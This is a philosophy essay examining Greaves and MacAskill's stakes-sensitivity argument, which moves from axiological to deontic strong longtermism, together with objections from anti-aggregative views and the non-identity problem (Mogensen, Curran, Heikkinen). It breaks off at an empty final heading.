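# The Stakes-Sensitivity Argument: From What Is Best for the Far Future to What We Ought to Do

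## How the argument moves from "best" to "ought"

The stakes-sensitivity argument in moral philosophy concerns what people alive today owe to the distant future. It belongs to the debate over longtermism, roughly the view that improving the long-term future is one of the main moral priorities of our time. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who developed the argument at Oxford University's Global Priorities Institute, defend a more ambitious view, which they call *strong longtermism*. It holds that nothing about our actions today matters more than their effects on the far future.

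Strong longtermism has an axiological version, about how good or bad outcomes and options are, and a deontic version, about what one ought to do, may do or must not do. Consequentialists hold that one ought always to do whatever has the best results, so for them the deontic version follows directly from the axiological one. For the many people, including many moral philosophers, who are not consequentialists, Greaves and MacAskill offer the stakes-sensitivity argument. It concludes that if far-future effects largely determine which options are best, they also largely determine what we ought to do.

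### Best but not obligatory

Two cases show why the step from "best" to "ought" needs an argument. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, imagine a child who asks a passer-by to wade into a shallow pond and fetch her football. Her joy would outweigh the passer-by's annoyance over ruined clothes, so wading in would have the best results. Yet the passer-by seems to do nothing wrong by staying dry. If the child were drowning, staying dry would be plainly wrong, even though wading in would still ruin the clothes.

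Non-consequentialists have two standard explanations of how an option can be best without being obligatory. In *Staking Our Future*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen uses both to describe the gap that longtermists have to bridge. The first is the side-constraint, an idea he takes from Robert Nozick, which is a moral limit on what one may do to people even for the sake of a better result. For example, a surgeon may not kill one patient to give the organs to five others. The second is the personal prerogative, which he takes from Samuel Scheffler. It permits people to give their own lives and projects more weight than an impartial observer would, so the passer-by may stay dry and let the football float away.

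### The two theses

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, state the axiological thesis in two clauses. In the most important decisions that people face today:

- (i) an option can be near-best overall only if it is near-best for the far future; and
- (ii) an option can be near-best overall only if it does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

The far future begins at some surprisingly distant date, say 100 years after the decision. Benefits are improvements on a status quo, taken here to be one where the money or time is wasted. An option is near-best when its benefit is close to the greatest available. If clause (i) holds, we can start looking for near-best options by considering only far-future effects. If clause (ii) holds, those effects also account for most of what makes the near-best options good.

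The deontic thesis has the same shape. In those same decisions:

- (i) the option one chooses ought to be near-best for the far future; and
- (ii) the option one chooses ought to do much more good in the far future than in the near future.

The theses cover only the most important decisions, as Wilkinson points out in *How to neglect the long term*. Greaves and MacAskill have in mind a society or an individual deciding how to spend money that could go to any cause, and an individual choosing a career. They do not need the theses to hold for other decisions.

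Both theses are about prospects at the time of the decision. The axiological thesis concerns ex ante value, the value an option has given the information then available, and the "ought" in the deontic thesis is relative to the credences, or degrees of belief, that the decision-maker ought to have. A government that stockpiles vaccines against a pandemic that never comes may therefore still have done what it ought to have done. But complacent beliefs do not excuse a government that ignores good evidence of danger, because the credences that count are the ones it should have had. The theses need to match in this way because facts about which option has the best prospects would not support an "ought" that depended on how things actually turned out. Greaves and MacAskill therefore set aside the minority of philosophers, G. E. Moore among them, who recognize only an objective "ought" of that kind.

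### The premises and the derivation

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- (P1) If the axiological stakes are very high, no serious side-constraints apply and the personal prerogatives are comparatively minor, then one ought to choose a near-best option.
- (P2) The most important decisions that people face today meet all three of these conditions.
- (C) So in those decisions one ought to choose a near-best option.

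Conclusion (C) does not mention the far future. Greaves and MacAskill add only that the deontic thesis follows from (C) together with the axiological thesis, but the steps are easy to fill in. Read "one ought to choose a near-best option" as the claim that every permissible option is near-best. Then, for today's most important decisions:

1. Every permissible option is near-best overall. This is (C).
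2. Every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future. This is clause (i) of the axiological thesis.
3. So every permissible option is near-best for the far future, which is clause (i) of the deontic thesis.
4. Every option that is near-best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future. This is clause (ii) of the axiological thesis.
5. So every permissible option does much more good in the far future than in the near future, which is clause (ii) of the deontic thesis.

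The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the deontic thesis has to reject P1, P2 or the axiological thesis. Of these, only P1 connects claims about value to claims about duty.

A toy example shows the pieces working together. Suppose that a foundation can spend its budget in one of three ways, with these benefits in arbitrary units:

| Option | Near future | Far future | Overall | Share of best overall |
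|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| B | 0.2 | 10 | 10.2 | 100% |
| C | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 34% |

Here, an option counts as near-best if it delivers at least 90% of the maximum overall benefit. The maximum is 10.2, so the threshold is 9.18, and only option B meets it. Option B is also the best option for the far future, where it does 50 times as much good as in the near future. Both clauses of the axiological thesis therefore hold for this choice. Option C does six times as much good in the far future as in the near future, but it is not near-best because it delivers only a third of the maximum.

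The figures in the table do not by themselves oblige the foundation to choose option B. Its trustees could accept every figure and still fund option A, arguing that they care about A and that nobody has a duty to do what is best. Under P1, however, they ought to choose B if a great deal is at stake, B violates nobody's rights, and giving up A requires comparatively little sacrifice from them.

Option B's large far-future share follows from a general result that Greaves and MacAskill prove. The result applies when the greatest far-future benefit available without net near-future harm is at least *n* times *N*, the greatest near-future benefit available. Any option that delivers at least 90% of the best overall benefit must then deliver at least 0.9*nN*. At most *N* of this can come from the near future, so at least (0.9*n* − 1)*N* comes from the far future. In the table *n* is 10, so a near-best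 option does at least eight times as much good in the far future as in the near future.

The table does not show whether the stakes are high. They clearly are if one unit is a thousand lives. But if one unit is a minute of a child's pleasure in getting her football back, option B is still near-best by the same margin, and nobody would call it a duty. Whether an option is near-best depends on proportions, and Greaves and MacAskill stress that the axiological thesis makes only comparative claims. The absolute size of the stakes has to enter separately, through P2, which relies on estimates of how many people the future may hold and how much a given sum can do for them.

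### How much P1 asks, and why accept it

P1 is weaker than it may look, because it does not apply where a serious side-constraint or a weighty prerogative stands in the way. One can accept it and still believe that torture is always wrong, or that a parent may always save the life of their own child, however much good is lost elsewhere. The essay *in defense of stakes sensitivity* compares P1 with moderate deontology, on which even the gravest constraints give way once enough is at stake. P1 does not require serious constraints to give way, so an absolutist can accept it.

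Greaves and MacAskill support P1 mainly with cases. Kant held that one should not lie even to save a friend's life, and a common complaint is that this view ignores the stakes. In wartime, people quite plausibly lose their ordinary prerogatives to enjoy luxuries, live with their families and even avoid serious risks to their lives. Thomas Nagel observed in 1978 that public morality tends to be more consequentialist than private morality. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that this is partly because governments usually make decisions with more at stake, though Nagel himself emphasized a different explanation.

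The cases do not all support P1 equally well. Kant's example concerns a constraint, whereas the main obstacle to a duty to give money or change career is a prerogative. The wartime example is more relevant, but it has other possible explanations. People who accepted rationing or went to the front may have owed this to their country or their comrades, regardless of the total good at stake. Officials have less claim to pursue personal projects with public money than private citizens have with their own, which could make public morality look more consequentialist even when the stakes are equal. Together, the examples make it hard to defend a morality in which the stakes never matter, but they are less decisive about whether what matters is the sum of impartial value.

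Greaves and MacAskill call P1 very similar to a well-known principle from Peter Singer, who devised the case of the drowning child. Singer argued in 1972 that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do so. P1 goes further in two respects. It covers producing something good as well as preventing something bad, and it can require us to sacrifice things that have some moral significance, as long as they are comparatively minor. Accepting Singer's principle therefore doesn't commit a reader to all of P1.

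Some philosophers, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson, deny that there is a property of goodness in the abstract that could make one whole state of the world simply better than another. If they are right, there is no axiology and there are no axiological stakes. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument as stated has no relevance for people who hold this view, but reply that these people must still explain why minor constraints and prerogatives give way when a huge amount is at stake. They think any such explanation will probably lead to similar conclusions by a similar route. But a follower of Thomson could explain the drowning case by what the passer-by owes to that particular child, and it is not obvious that this explanation would extend to people who may live thousands of years from now.

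### From the 2019 wording to the 2025 chapter

In September 2019, Greaves and MacAskill defended an early, bolder form of the argument in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They claimed that in "a wide class of decision situations", the option that is best, or that one ought to choose, is among a fairly small group of options whose effects on the very long run are best. Their leading example was Shivani, a philanthropist with $10,000 who wants only to improve the world as much as possible. The stakes-sensitivity argument was for people with other aims, since Shivani's aim already commits her to the best option and the gap between what is best and what she ought to do hardly arises.

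The 2019 version of the argument also had two premises. The first was that the options best for the long run are enormously better overall than even the options best for the short run. The second, which Mogensen named the Stakes Principle, was that when the axiological stakes are very high, they tend to outweigh non-consequentialist constraints and prerogatives, so that one ought simply to do what is best.

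The 2021 wording is weaker in two ways. First, in 2019 high stakes would tend to override constraints and prerogatives, whereas the 2021 principle applies only to cases where there are no serious constraints and prerogatives are relatively weak. Second, "best" became "near-best". If the toy example also included an option D, with no near-future benefit and a far-future benefit of 9.5, D would deliver 93% of the maximum. The foundation would have to choose B under the Stakes Principle, but could choose either B or D under P1.

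The revision also dealt with some objections. In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill had to answer critics who hold that some prerogatives are absolute. They replied that few people accept such views, and that the point would seldom matter anyway. Perhaps nobody is ever required to give up their own life or their child's, or to live on $2 a day, but the usual choice is whether to switch careers, live somewhat more frugally or send a donation elsewhere. The 2021 principle already allows for absolute prerogatives, and Greaves and MacAskill now use the reply about modest sacrifices to support P2.

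Greaves and colleagues stated the principle less carefully in their chapter for a general audience. They held that we must perform the action with the best effects whenever those effects are much better than those of the alternatives and any difference in personal sacrifice is comparatively small. This version has no clause about side-constraints. Taken literally, it would oblige a surgeon to kill one patient for organs that could save many others, so long as the surgeon had little to lose. Thornley's *Summary*, a short guide to the 2021 paper, restores the missing condition.

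"The Case for Strong Longtermism" has since become a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, an open-access volume edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (Oxford University Press, 2025). *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, a reply to another chapter of the book, quotes the principle and the first clause of the deontic thesis with exactly the 2021 wording. So the current debate is about the narrower principle, and criticisms of the 2019 version may not apply to it.

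### When are the stakes "high"?

One of those criticisms concerns the phrase "the axiological stakes are high." Much of the Stakes Principle's appeal comes from the image of a pair of scales, in which enough good on one side must eventually outweigh whatever is on the other. Mogensen grants that this is a natural way to think, but points out that the phrase could mean two quite different things.

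Saying that the stakes are high could mean that so much value is at stake that constraints and prerogatives are insignificant in comparison. The Stakes Principle is then true by definition, but we can't use it to settle a case, because we would first have to know whether the constraints and prerogatives in that case give way, which is what the principle was meant to establish.

Alternatively, the phrase could mean just that a lot of value is at stake. Mogensen admits that "a lot" is vague, but on this reading the principle makes a substantive claim about how the amount of good at stake affects our duties, and a counterexample can refute it. He believes he has one, in which trivial benefits to a vast number of people add up to a great deal of good but do not justify leaving one person in agony. Curran (2025) also traces the case for a duty to benefit the far future to an assumption about adding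 up benefits.

The revised P1 avoids only part of this difficulty. Because it lists constraints and prerogatives separately from the stakes, one can measure the stakes in lives or welfare without deciding in advance what they outweigh. But if a prerogative counts as "comparatively" minor whenever the good at stake outweighs it, P1 is again close to true by definition, though it still assumes that doing good is a duty when no constraint or prerogative applies. Most of the dispute is then about P2, where a defender has to show that the good at stake outweighs people's prerogative to spend their money and careers on what they care about.

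If a prerogative is instead minor by some independent standard, such as the share of a person's income or working life that it protects, P1 is informative but open to counterexamples. Thornley applies an independent standard to the stakes themselves, counting them as high when some actions have much better effects than all others. That test is easy to apply, but Mogensen's example also meets it, because tiny benefits to enough people can make one option's effects much better than another's.

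## Can tiny benefits to vast numbers of people add up to a duty?

Mogensen takes his counterexample, Transmitter Room, from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is stuck under electrical equipment at a television station and is receiving painful shocks. You can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match that has an hour left. Many people think you ought to free him, no matter how many viewers will miss the match.

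Watching a match is a small good. Goodness has the Archimedean property if enough units of any good, however small, are worth more than one unit of any other. If it does, then with enough viewers it is better to leave Jones where he is, and the value at stake grows without limit as viewers are added. If you ought to free him anyway, high stakes do not settle what you ought to do. Mogensen adds that if freeing Jones is even permissible, then a principle that requires you to leave him is false.

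### Why not blame the ranking of outcomes?

One could reply that leaving Jones is never better, because one person's agony is worse than any number of interrupted matches. The trouble with this reply is a well-known spectrum argument:

1. Compare Jones's pain with slightly milder pain suffered by a much larger group. It seems better to relieve the group.
2. Compare that group with a still larger one whose pain is slightly milder again. It seems better to relieve the larger group.
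3. Continue until the people in the group suffer only the annoyance of missing a match.
4. "Better than" is transitive: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. So it is better to spare enough viewers their annoyance than to relieve Jones.

Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to give up transitivity, as a few philosophers do, or find a step at which slightly milder pain for vastly more people is not worse.

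A parallel argument seems to show that you ought to leave Jones, since at each step you ought to help the larger group. But it works only if "ought to do this rather than that" is also transitive, and Mogensen uses a case from Johann Frick and Frances Kamm to show that it may not be. A train is heading for five people. You ought to divert it towards one person, killing them, rather than let it kill the five. You also ought to let it kill the five rather than push that one person into its path, which would stop the train but leave them with a life barely worth living. By transitivity, you ought to divert the train towards that person rather than push them into its path. Yet pushing is better for that person, who would otherwise die, and worse for nobody.

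The train case shows that duties, unlike values, can fail to be transitive, but it does not show that this happens in Jones's case. The train case depends on a constraint against using a person as a means, whereas every step from Jones to the viewers is a choice about whom to help. Non-consequentialists still need to explain where the chain of duties breaks.

### Does the case defeat the 2021 premise?

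Mogensen used Transmitter Room against the 2019 Stakes Principle, but the case also seems to meet the conditions of the narrower P1. Leaving Jones where he is does nothing to him, so no side-constraint forbids it, and you have no personal project at stake. With enough viewers, freeing Jones produces only a small fraction of the available benefit, so it is not near-best, and P1 requires you to leave him.

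A defender could count Jones's claim to rescue as a serious constraint. That would save P1 but create the same problem for P2, because people dying of treatable diseases seem to have the same kind of claim on a philanthropist's money. Greaves and MacAskill instead list the refusal to add up small benefits as one way of resisting P1, and they try to answer it directly. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, responds to the 2019 wording but doubts that the choice of version matters much.

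### From small benefits to small chances

Some long-term projects would reliably deliver small benefits. In one of Heikkinen's cases, Lisa can spend $1 million on saving one patient's life or on a foundation that will treat at least a million minor ailments over several centuries. But most longtermists care about catastrophes, where future people stand to lose far more than a small benefit. Anti-aggregative views still bear on these cases because a typical long-term project gives each future person only a tiny chance of a large benefit.

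Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, builds a case called Catastrophic Risk around this point. Arthur, a philanthropist, can either pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise certainly die or fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of an AI-related catastrophe that would kill them all, and funding the research would halve that risk.

| | Treat the ten patients | Fund the research |
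|---|---|---|
| People who could benefit | 10 | 100 million |
| Reduction in each person's risk of death | Nearly 100% | 1 in 2 million |
| Expected lives saved | About 10 | 50 |
| Chance of saving anyone | Nearly 100% | 1 in 2 million |

The research saves 40 more lives in expectation, but fully non-aggregative views favour the patients. On these views, we compare claims one pair at a time and satisfy the strongest. The best-known is Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle permitting it. Each person may object only on their own behalf. If we judge claims ex ante, by each person's prospects, every patient has almost a whole life at stake, while each of the 100 million has a two-millionth of a life at stake.

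Partially aggregative views are harder to apply, because they allow claims to add up when they are close enough in strength to be "relevant" to one another. For example, saving ten people from quadriplegia may outweigh saving one from death, but preventing any number of headaches cannot. To decide whether a tiny risk of death is relevant to near-certain death, Curran uses a *sacrifice test* drawn from Alex Voorhoeve's work. My claim to avoid a smaller harm is relevant to your claim to avoid a larger one only if I am permitted to refuse to suffer the smaller harm to spare you the larger. It would be wrong for me to refuse to suffer a headache to save your life, so headaches are irrelevant to death.

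Suppose Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a fairly dangerous road. No traffic is in sight, but visibility is poor, and there is a very small chance that a vehicle will kill him if he crosses. Most people would say that he has to cross. By the sacrifice test, then, a tiny risk of death is irrelevant to a large one, and partially aggregative views also favour the ten patients. Curran accepts that some people may react differently to an abstract version, in which Harry has to enter a lottery with a low risk of death, but puts more weight on everyday cases.

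### Shared risks

The ex post perspective looks more promising for longtermists because it focuses on whoever would actually die, and a death in the far future is as serious as a death today. But much depends on whether people face the risk separately or together. Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, compares two cases. In one, you give 1,000 sick people a medicine that lowers each person's risk of dying by 0.001, independently of the others. In the other, 1,000 people are aboard a ship, and you lower its chance of sinking by 0.001. Either way you save one life in expectation. But the medicine has a 63% chance of saving at least one person (1 − 0.999^1000), while making the ship safer has a 0.1% chance of saving anyone.

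Arthur's donation is like the action on the ship. If the 100 million faced independent risks, he could expect about 50 fewer deaths and could tell the ten patients so. But either everyone in the country dies or nobody does, so there is no outcome in which 50 people are saved, and Arthur is almost certain that his donation will make no difference. Curran therefore counts 100 million claims against death, each discounted by 99.99995%. Each is weaker than a patient's claim. We also may not add them together, because a one-in-two-million chance of death still fails the sacrifice test, and Arthur cannot justify abandoning the ten by pointing to anyone he expects to save.

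If this is right, funding the research is wrong, not just optional. Heikkinen applies this point to effective altruists, who aim to do as much good as they can with limited resources and may not mind whether doing so is a duty. The failure of an argument for an obligation matters less to them than an argument that the best option is forbidden.

Partial aggregationists could avoid the result by judging which harms are relevant to one another before discounting for probability. Death is relevant to death, so the 100 million claims would count, and together they would be worth 50 lives. Curran replies with the example of a new flight path that would save many travellers time but expose the one inhabitant of a remote island to a tiny risk of death from a falling plane. The flight path seems justifiable. But if we judge relevance before discounting, inconvenience is irrelevant to death, so we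 could never impose even the smallest risk of death for the sake of convenience.

This is a serious problem for the reversed order, but it does not show that discounting first gives the right answer in every case. How to extend partial aggregation to risk is still an open question, which Francis (2024) addresses in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*.

### How far the objection reaches

The objection holds even if catastrophe is likely, because the claims are weak as long as we can reduce the danger only slightly. Curran allows exceptions for projects that are very likely to change the future, such as leaving money in trust. The objection may also weaken if future people will be very badly off, since their claims might then deserve extra weight. Speeding up human progress is another fairly dependable way to change the future, but advancing it by five years might benefit each person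 only slightly.

Moreno reaches a similar conclusion from a stricter view inspired by John Taurek, on which the number of people helped never counts in itself. When discounted for the chance of success, this view favours the near and medium term, while leaving room for work on extinction risks that we can reduce substantially. Without that discount, it seems to favour the far future, because the worst-off person who will ever live has probably not yet been born.

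The question is harder for AI risk because a catastrophe could also kill people alive today. In Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author argue that contractualists should generally prefer charities like the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, to work on existential risk. They imagine that you can remove either Amy's 50% risk of dying within the hour or a 1% risk facing each of 200 other people. In expectation, helping the 200 saves two lives and helping Amy saves half a life, but Amy's claim probably takes priority. They concede, however, that work on AI risk would take priority if the danger to people alive today were high enough and a donor could reduce it enough.

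Their preference for bednets is harder to defend than it looks. They acknowledge that a donation to a bednet charity gives each of many people a fairly small reduction in risk. Their reasoning about Amy implies that a patient who will certainly die without treatment would have a stronger claim than any of those people.

### Does the objection prove too much?

Greaves and MacAskill think this kind of reasoning would also rule out duties we plainly have. They mention a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, and people deciding whether to vote, join an important protest or cut their carbon emissions. In each case the expected benefit to any other individual is tiny. Yet in at least some of these cases people have a duty to act, and the most natural explanation, they argue, is that so much is at stake overall.

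In a footnote, they concede that none of the examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, so they may differ from a choice between the near and the far future. Heikkinen similarly argues that partial aggregationists can accept that small benefits sometimes matter, while denying that they can outweigh a much stronger competing claim. On this view, one can have a duty to vote, but not when voting means leaving someone to die. Heikkinen adds that everyone, including people who aggregate without restriction, has trouble explaining why we should vote or cut emissions when one person's contribution seems to make no difference.

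This reply works better for the examples of voting and emissions than for the example of the war. The soldier has a very strong competing claim because he may lose his life. An anti-aggregationist would have to explain his duty by appeal to loyalty instead.

Mogensen uses Transmitter Room against the Stakes Principle, but he does not think the same reasoning defeats longtermism. That reasoning is harder to defend in public health cases. Suppose we can either cure one dying person or vaccinate a whole population against the disease. If identified lives had absolute priority over statistical ones (those we expect to save without knowing whose they are), we would have to cure the one person even if vaccination saved trillions. Mogensen finds it plausible to give an identified life some extra weight, but not absolute priority. He concludes that the central difficulty for longtermism is instead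 that our choices affect who will exist.

The vaccination case is a strong objection to ex ante views but a weaker one to Curran's ex post argument, because a vaccination campaign will almost certainly save many people. But vaccines also raise a problem for the ex post perspective, which Heikkinen illustrates with a simplified case from Frick. One vaccine fails in 1% of a million children, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. Another protects everyone except 10,000 children with a known gene, whom it kills. Both programmes result in 10,000 deaths, so they look the same ex post. Ex ante, we can see why the first is better, since no child faces certain death under it.

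A closer test of the ex post argument is a disaster that threatens everyone at once. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, describes a city of ten million people beneath a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing them all. An engineering project would remove the danger and so save 5,000 lives in expectation, but the money could instead save Donald, who will otherwise die of an illness. On both perspectives, contractualism favours Donald. Curran calls this a hard bullet to bite and suggests two ways to avoid it:

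- **Judge whole programmes.** A government that protects many cities from many hazards can expect to save lives somewhere, even if each project will probably save nobody. Long-term projects are too unlikely to succeed for this to help them. If each had the same chance of success as Arthur's donation, it would take about two million independent projects to reach a 63% chance of saving anyone.
- **Take a longer view.** Earthquake-resistant buildings reliably save lives when an earthquake comes, so over a long enough period they probably will. Waiting does not help in the same way when the problem is our lack of control over the far future.

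Neither defence is complete. If we compare claims strictly in pairs, the claim of one person facing certain death still outweighs a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives, and a useless project could gain approval by being made part of a successful programme. The appeal to time may also readmit some longtermist projects, since a lasting and reliable system for deflecting asteroids would have much in common with earthquake-resistant buildings.

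### Who bears which cost

Heikkinen thinks that longtermists should argue against anti-aggregative views rather than try to accommodate them. If longtermists counted only claims comparable to those of people in need today, few of their actual projects would be justified, except perhaps those aimed at preventing extreme suffering. Even preventing extinction might not qualify, because coming into existence, if it is a benefit at all, is plausibly a smaller one than escaping extreme poverty.

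Following this advice is a particular problem for the stakes-sensitivity argument, because many of the non-consequentialists the argument is meant for hold partially aggregative views. Longtermists who aggregate without restriction also have to leave Jones to his shocks when the audience is large enough. In Heikkinen's example, they would even have to let someone die to prevent enough broken fingernails.

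Their opponents face the opposite problem. If they keep to their view, they have to save Donald rather than the city under the volcano, and on the ex ante version they have to help one patient rather than carry out a mass vaccination campaign. Curran suspects that no moral theory can consistently protect people like Jones and also let us attend to shared catastrophic risks.

Some of them soften the view instead. Following Frick, Heikkinen treats the strongest individual claim as only one of the things that make an act right or wrong. On this pluralist view, a donor may give cash to about a thousand poor households instead of funding AI research with a higher expected value, unless that value is overwhelmingly higher. But longtermists believe it often is. A pluralist who accepts their estimates could therefore agree with them about the far future. The pluralist would then have to explain why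 a one-in-two-million chance of survival adds to the total when an hour of football does not.

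## Does a better future give us a duty or only a reason?

Almost anything we do to change the far future will also change who lives in it, because even small changes affect who meets whom and when they conceive. This leads to the non-identity problem, in which a project may make the future much better without making it better for anyone, since the people in it would not otherwise have existed. Mogensen sees this as longtermism's central difficulty and begins with a choice about one child.

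### Hiroko's choice

Hiroko wants to have a child but has caught an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be blind. If she waits a year, the infection will clear and she will have a different child, who can see. Mogensen assumes that blindness lowers a person's welfare, and invites readers who disagree to substitute another condition. Many people think Hiroko ought to wait. Mogensen agrees that waiting would be better and that she has a moral reason to wait, but he doubts that it is her duty.

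The number of people is the same either way, so we don't need to settle whether adding happy people makes the world better. Many philosophers who deny that it does are still attracted to Derek Parfit's Same-Number Quality Claim: of two populations of equal size, the one with the higher average well-being is better, other things being equal.

Mogensen then changes the case in two ways:

- Suppose that Hiroko can have a blind child now or no child at all. It seems permissible to have the blind child.
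- Suppose that she can have a sighted child now or no child at all. It seems permissible to have no child.

If Hiroko may choose a blind child over no child, and no child over a sighted child, then it seems she may also choose a blind child over a sighted one. This inference is not conclusive, because permissions are not always transitive. But Mogensen thinks that anyone who says Hiroko must wait needs to explain why it fails here.

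Sacrifice might explain the difference between the two cases, since forbidding Hiroko to have the blind child would deprive her of motherhood in the first variation but not in the original case. But in the first variation, having the blind child still seems permissible even if she would be just as happy without children. The fact that waiting is better doesn't explain a duty to wait either, because having a sighted child is plausibly also better than having none, and hardly anyone thinks that is a duty.

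Elizabeth Harman instead argues that Hiroko harms a child by creating it in a damaged state, and has no excuse if another option offers similar benefits without the harm. Mogensen replies that a doctor who can save only one of two patients may save either, even if only one would have a painful recovery.

Rescue cases suggest an explanation that Mogensen does not consider. In an example from the philosopher Joe Horton, you can save one or both of two children from a collapsing building, but you will lose your arms whether you save one or both. You are allowed to save neither, and you are allowed to save one if you cannot save both. But if you can save both at the same sacrifice, it is wrong to save only one. Perhaps Hiroko is likewise allowed to have no child, but if she decides to have one, it would be wrong to have the worse-off child.

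The cases differ because the child left in the building has a complaint against you, whereas nobody has a complaint against Hiroko if she conceives now. Whether this matters depends on whether an act can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular. Roger Crisp sees little reason to deny that it can. He suggests that impersonal beneficence could be what W. D. Ross called a prima facie duty, one that holds other things being equal. Hiroko could then have a duty to wait, even though she would owe it to nobody.

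Mogensen also gives a reason to distrust the intuition that the woman must wait to conceive. If she could have a child with normal senses now or one with extraordinary senses later, few people would say she had to wait. The intuition seems to depend on whether the child would fall below some standard of normality, and he doubts that any such standard matters so much. People in the far future will probably be richer and healthier than we are, so most long-term improvements would replace people who would have done well with people who do even better. A duty to make the improvement is hardest to believe in when the choice is of this kind.

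### Repeating the choice

Little is at stake in Hiroko's choice compared with the whole future of humanity, so a defender of P1 could say that it tells us nothing about high-stakes cases. Mogensen's answer is to repeat it:

1. If Hiroko may conceive without delay once, she may do so each time she faces the same choice.
2. So, if she expects to face it again and again, she may resolve in advance never to delay.
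3. The value lost under this plan grows in proportion to the number of repetitions. If waiting adds 10 units of welfare each time, a million repetitions lose 10 million units.
4. So she may adopt a plan that is worse than the alternative by any amount we like.

The move from single choices to a plan is the weakest part of this argument. You may turn down any one charity appeal, but it does not follow that you may resolve to turn down every appeal for the rest of your life. Mogensen could reply that the charity case depends on a separate duty to help people reasonably often, and that Hiroko has no similar duty to have better-off children reasonably often. But his dispute with the defenders of P1 is about whether enough lost welfare creates such a duty.

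### Reasons that permit without requiring

If Mogensen is right, a vast amount of value can be at stake without creating a duty to promote it. This is surprising because we tend to assume three things. First, whatever is valuable gives us a reason to promote it, in proportion to its value. Second, we ought to act on that reason unless a strong enough reason opposes it. Third, if we morally ought to do something, it is our duty. Mogensen accepts the first assumption and rejects one of the other two.

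To do so, he borrows a distinction from the philosopher Joshua Gert. A reason's *justifying strength* is its power to make an otherwise wrong act permissible. Its *requiring strength* is its power to make it wrong not to act on it. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch, but you could instead attempt a dangerous rescue or stay at home playing video games:

- You may attempt the rescue rather than keep the promise.
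- You may play video games rather than attempt the rescue.
- You may not play video games rather than keep the promise.

The chance to save a life justifies breaking the promise, so it has a lot of justifying strength. But it has little requiring strength, because the rescue is so dangerous that you don't have to give up even an afternoon's fun to attempt it, whereas the promise can oblige you to give up that fun.

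Some reasons may have no requiring strength. Self-interest can excuse you from helping others, but you do not usually act immorally if you neglect your own interests. According to the *Non-Requiring View*, the fact that someone would have a life worth living is likewise a reason to create them that has no requiring strength, only justifying strength in proportion to how good the life would be. This explains why waiting is better for Hiroko but not a duty. It also explains why couples need not have children, and why they may have them despite the burden on their existing children or the environment.

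Most people also believe that a couple must not conceive a child whose life would be full of suffering. Mogensen therefore amends the view so that the reason against creating a life not worth living does have requiring strength. He calls the result the *Non-Requiring View+*. The two versions have different implications for the far future:

| Aim | Non-Requiring View | Non-Requiring View+ |
|---|---|---|
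| Prevent extinction so that future people can exist | Permissible even at a considerable cost, but not a duty | The same, and the good lives can justify the miserable ones that come with them |
| Raise future welfare by changing who exists | Better, but not a duty | The same, if all the lives are worth living |
| Prevent miserable lives | No verdict | A duty, unless something justifies allowing them |

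On either version, human extinction still matters, because a catastrophe would kill people alive today, who have ordinary claims to protection. But both versions remove any duty based on the good lives that would otherwise follow, and longtermists' estimates of what is at stake rest mostly on those lives. A duty to prevent extinction could also have another source. Kaczmarek and Beard suggest that people who make sacrifices for our good entrust us with a duty to get as much value from those sacrifices as possible. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns objects that we cannot derive obligations from making sacrifices worthwhile.

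If humanity survives, some people will almost certainly have lives of terrible suffering. On one view that Jeff McMahan considers, the good in a life can cancel only the bad in that same life. If we also have a duty to prevent miserable lives, we seem to have a duty to let humanity die out, or at least to shrink it greatly. The Non-Requiring View+ is similar but avoids this awkward result, because one person's good life can help to justify allowing another person's bad one, though presumably only if we could not have the good lives without the bad. If two possible futures contain equally good lives but one also contains more misery, we would have a duty to choose the one with less misery. Longtermists who want to prevent future suffering could therefore keep much of their case for a duty.

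The far future can still excuse a great deal on either version. Curran argued that Arthur would act wrongly if he funded AI research instead of treating ten dying patients. But if possible future lives have justifying strength in proportion to their value, he is permitted, though not required, to fund the research. Enough possible lives could then also excuse very serious failures towards people alive today, so Mogensen's view needs side-constraints or some other limit on what future happiness can justify.

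### The climate reply

Greaves and MacAskill think the appeal to non-identity proves too much. Governments clearly ought to take significant action against climate change, but almost all the expected damage will affect people not yet born. The Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change, puts the vast majority of the damage after 2100. Any policy to limit it will also change who those people are. If their welfare creates no duties, it may seem that concern for welfare does not oblige us to act, even though inaction will make life worse for centuries.

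Mogensen can say that governments have strong moral reasons to act, which justify imposing burdens on people today. But this does not fully answer the objection, which is about whether governments are obliged to act. Anyone who thinks a government does wrong by ignoring climate change has to find a reason with requiring strength. Some people already alive will suffer from the damage, and on the Non-Requiring View+ we also have a duty to prevent lives that are not worth living. We may also have duties to protect other species. Together these considerations could support significant action, though probably less than if all the damage counted toward the obligation.

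Appealing to harm is less straightforward. The philosopher Charlotte Franziska Unruh notes that causing harm seems worse than failing to produce a benefit, and emitting carbon looks like causing harm. But people who owe their existence to a high-emission policy are not worse off because of it. To say that the policy harms them, we need an account like Harman's, on which an act can harm someone without making them worse off.

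Even if the climate reply succeeds, it supports only something weaker than P1, because a government can have a duty to cut emissions substantially without having a duty to choose a near-best policy. But the reply could still seriously undermine the Non-Requiring View, which is true only if good future lives have no requiring strength at all. If each has even a little, and these small amounts add up, a large enough future will create a duty.

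### Is there a general duty to do good?

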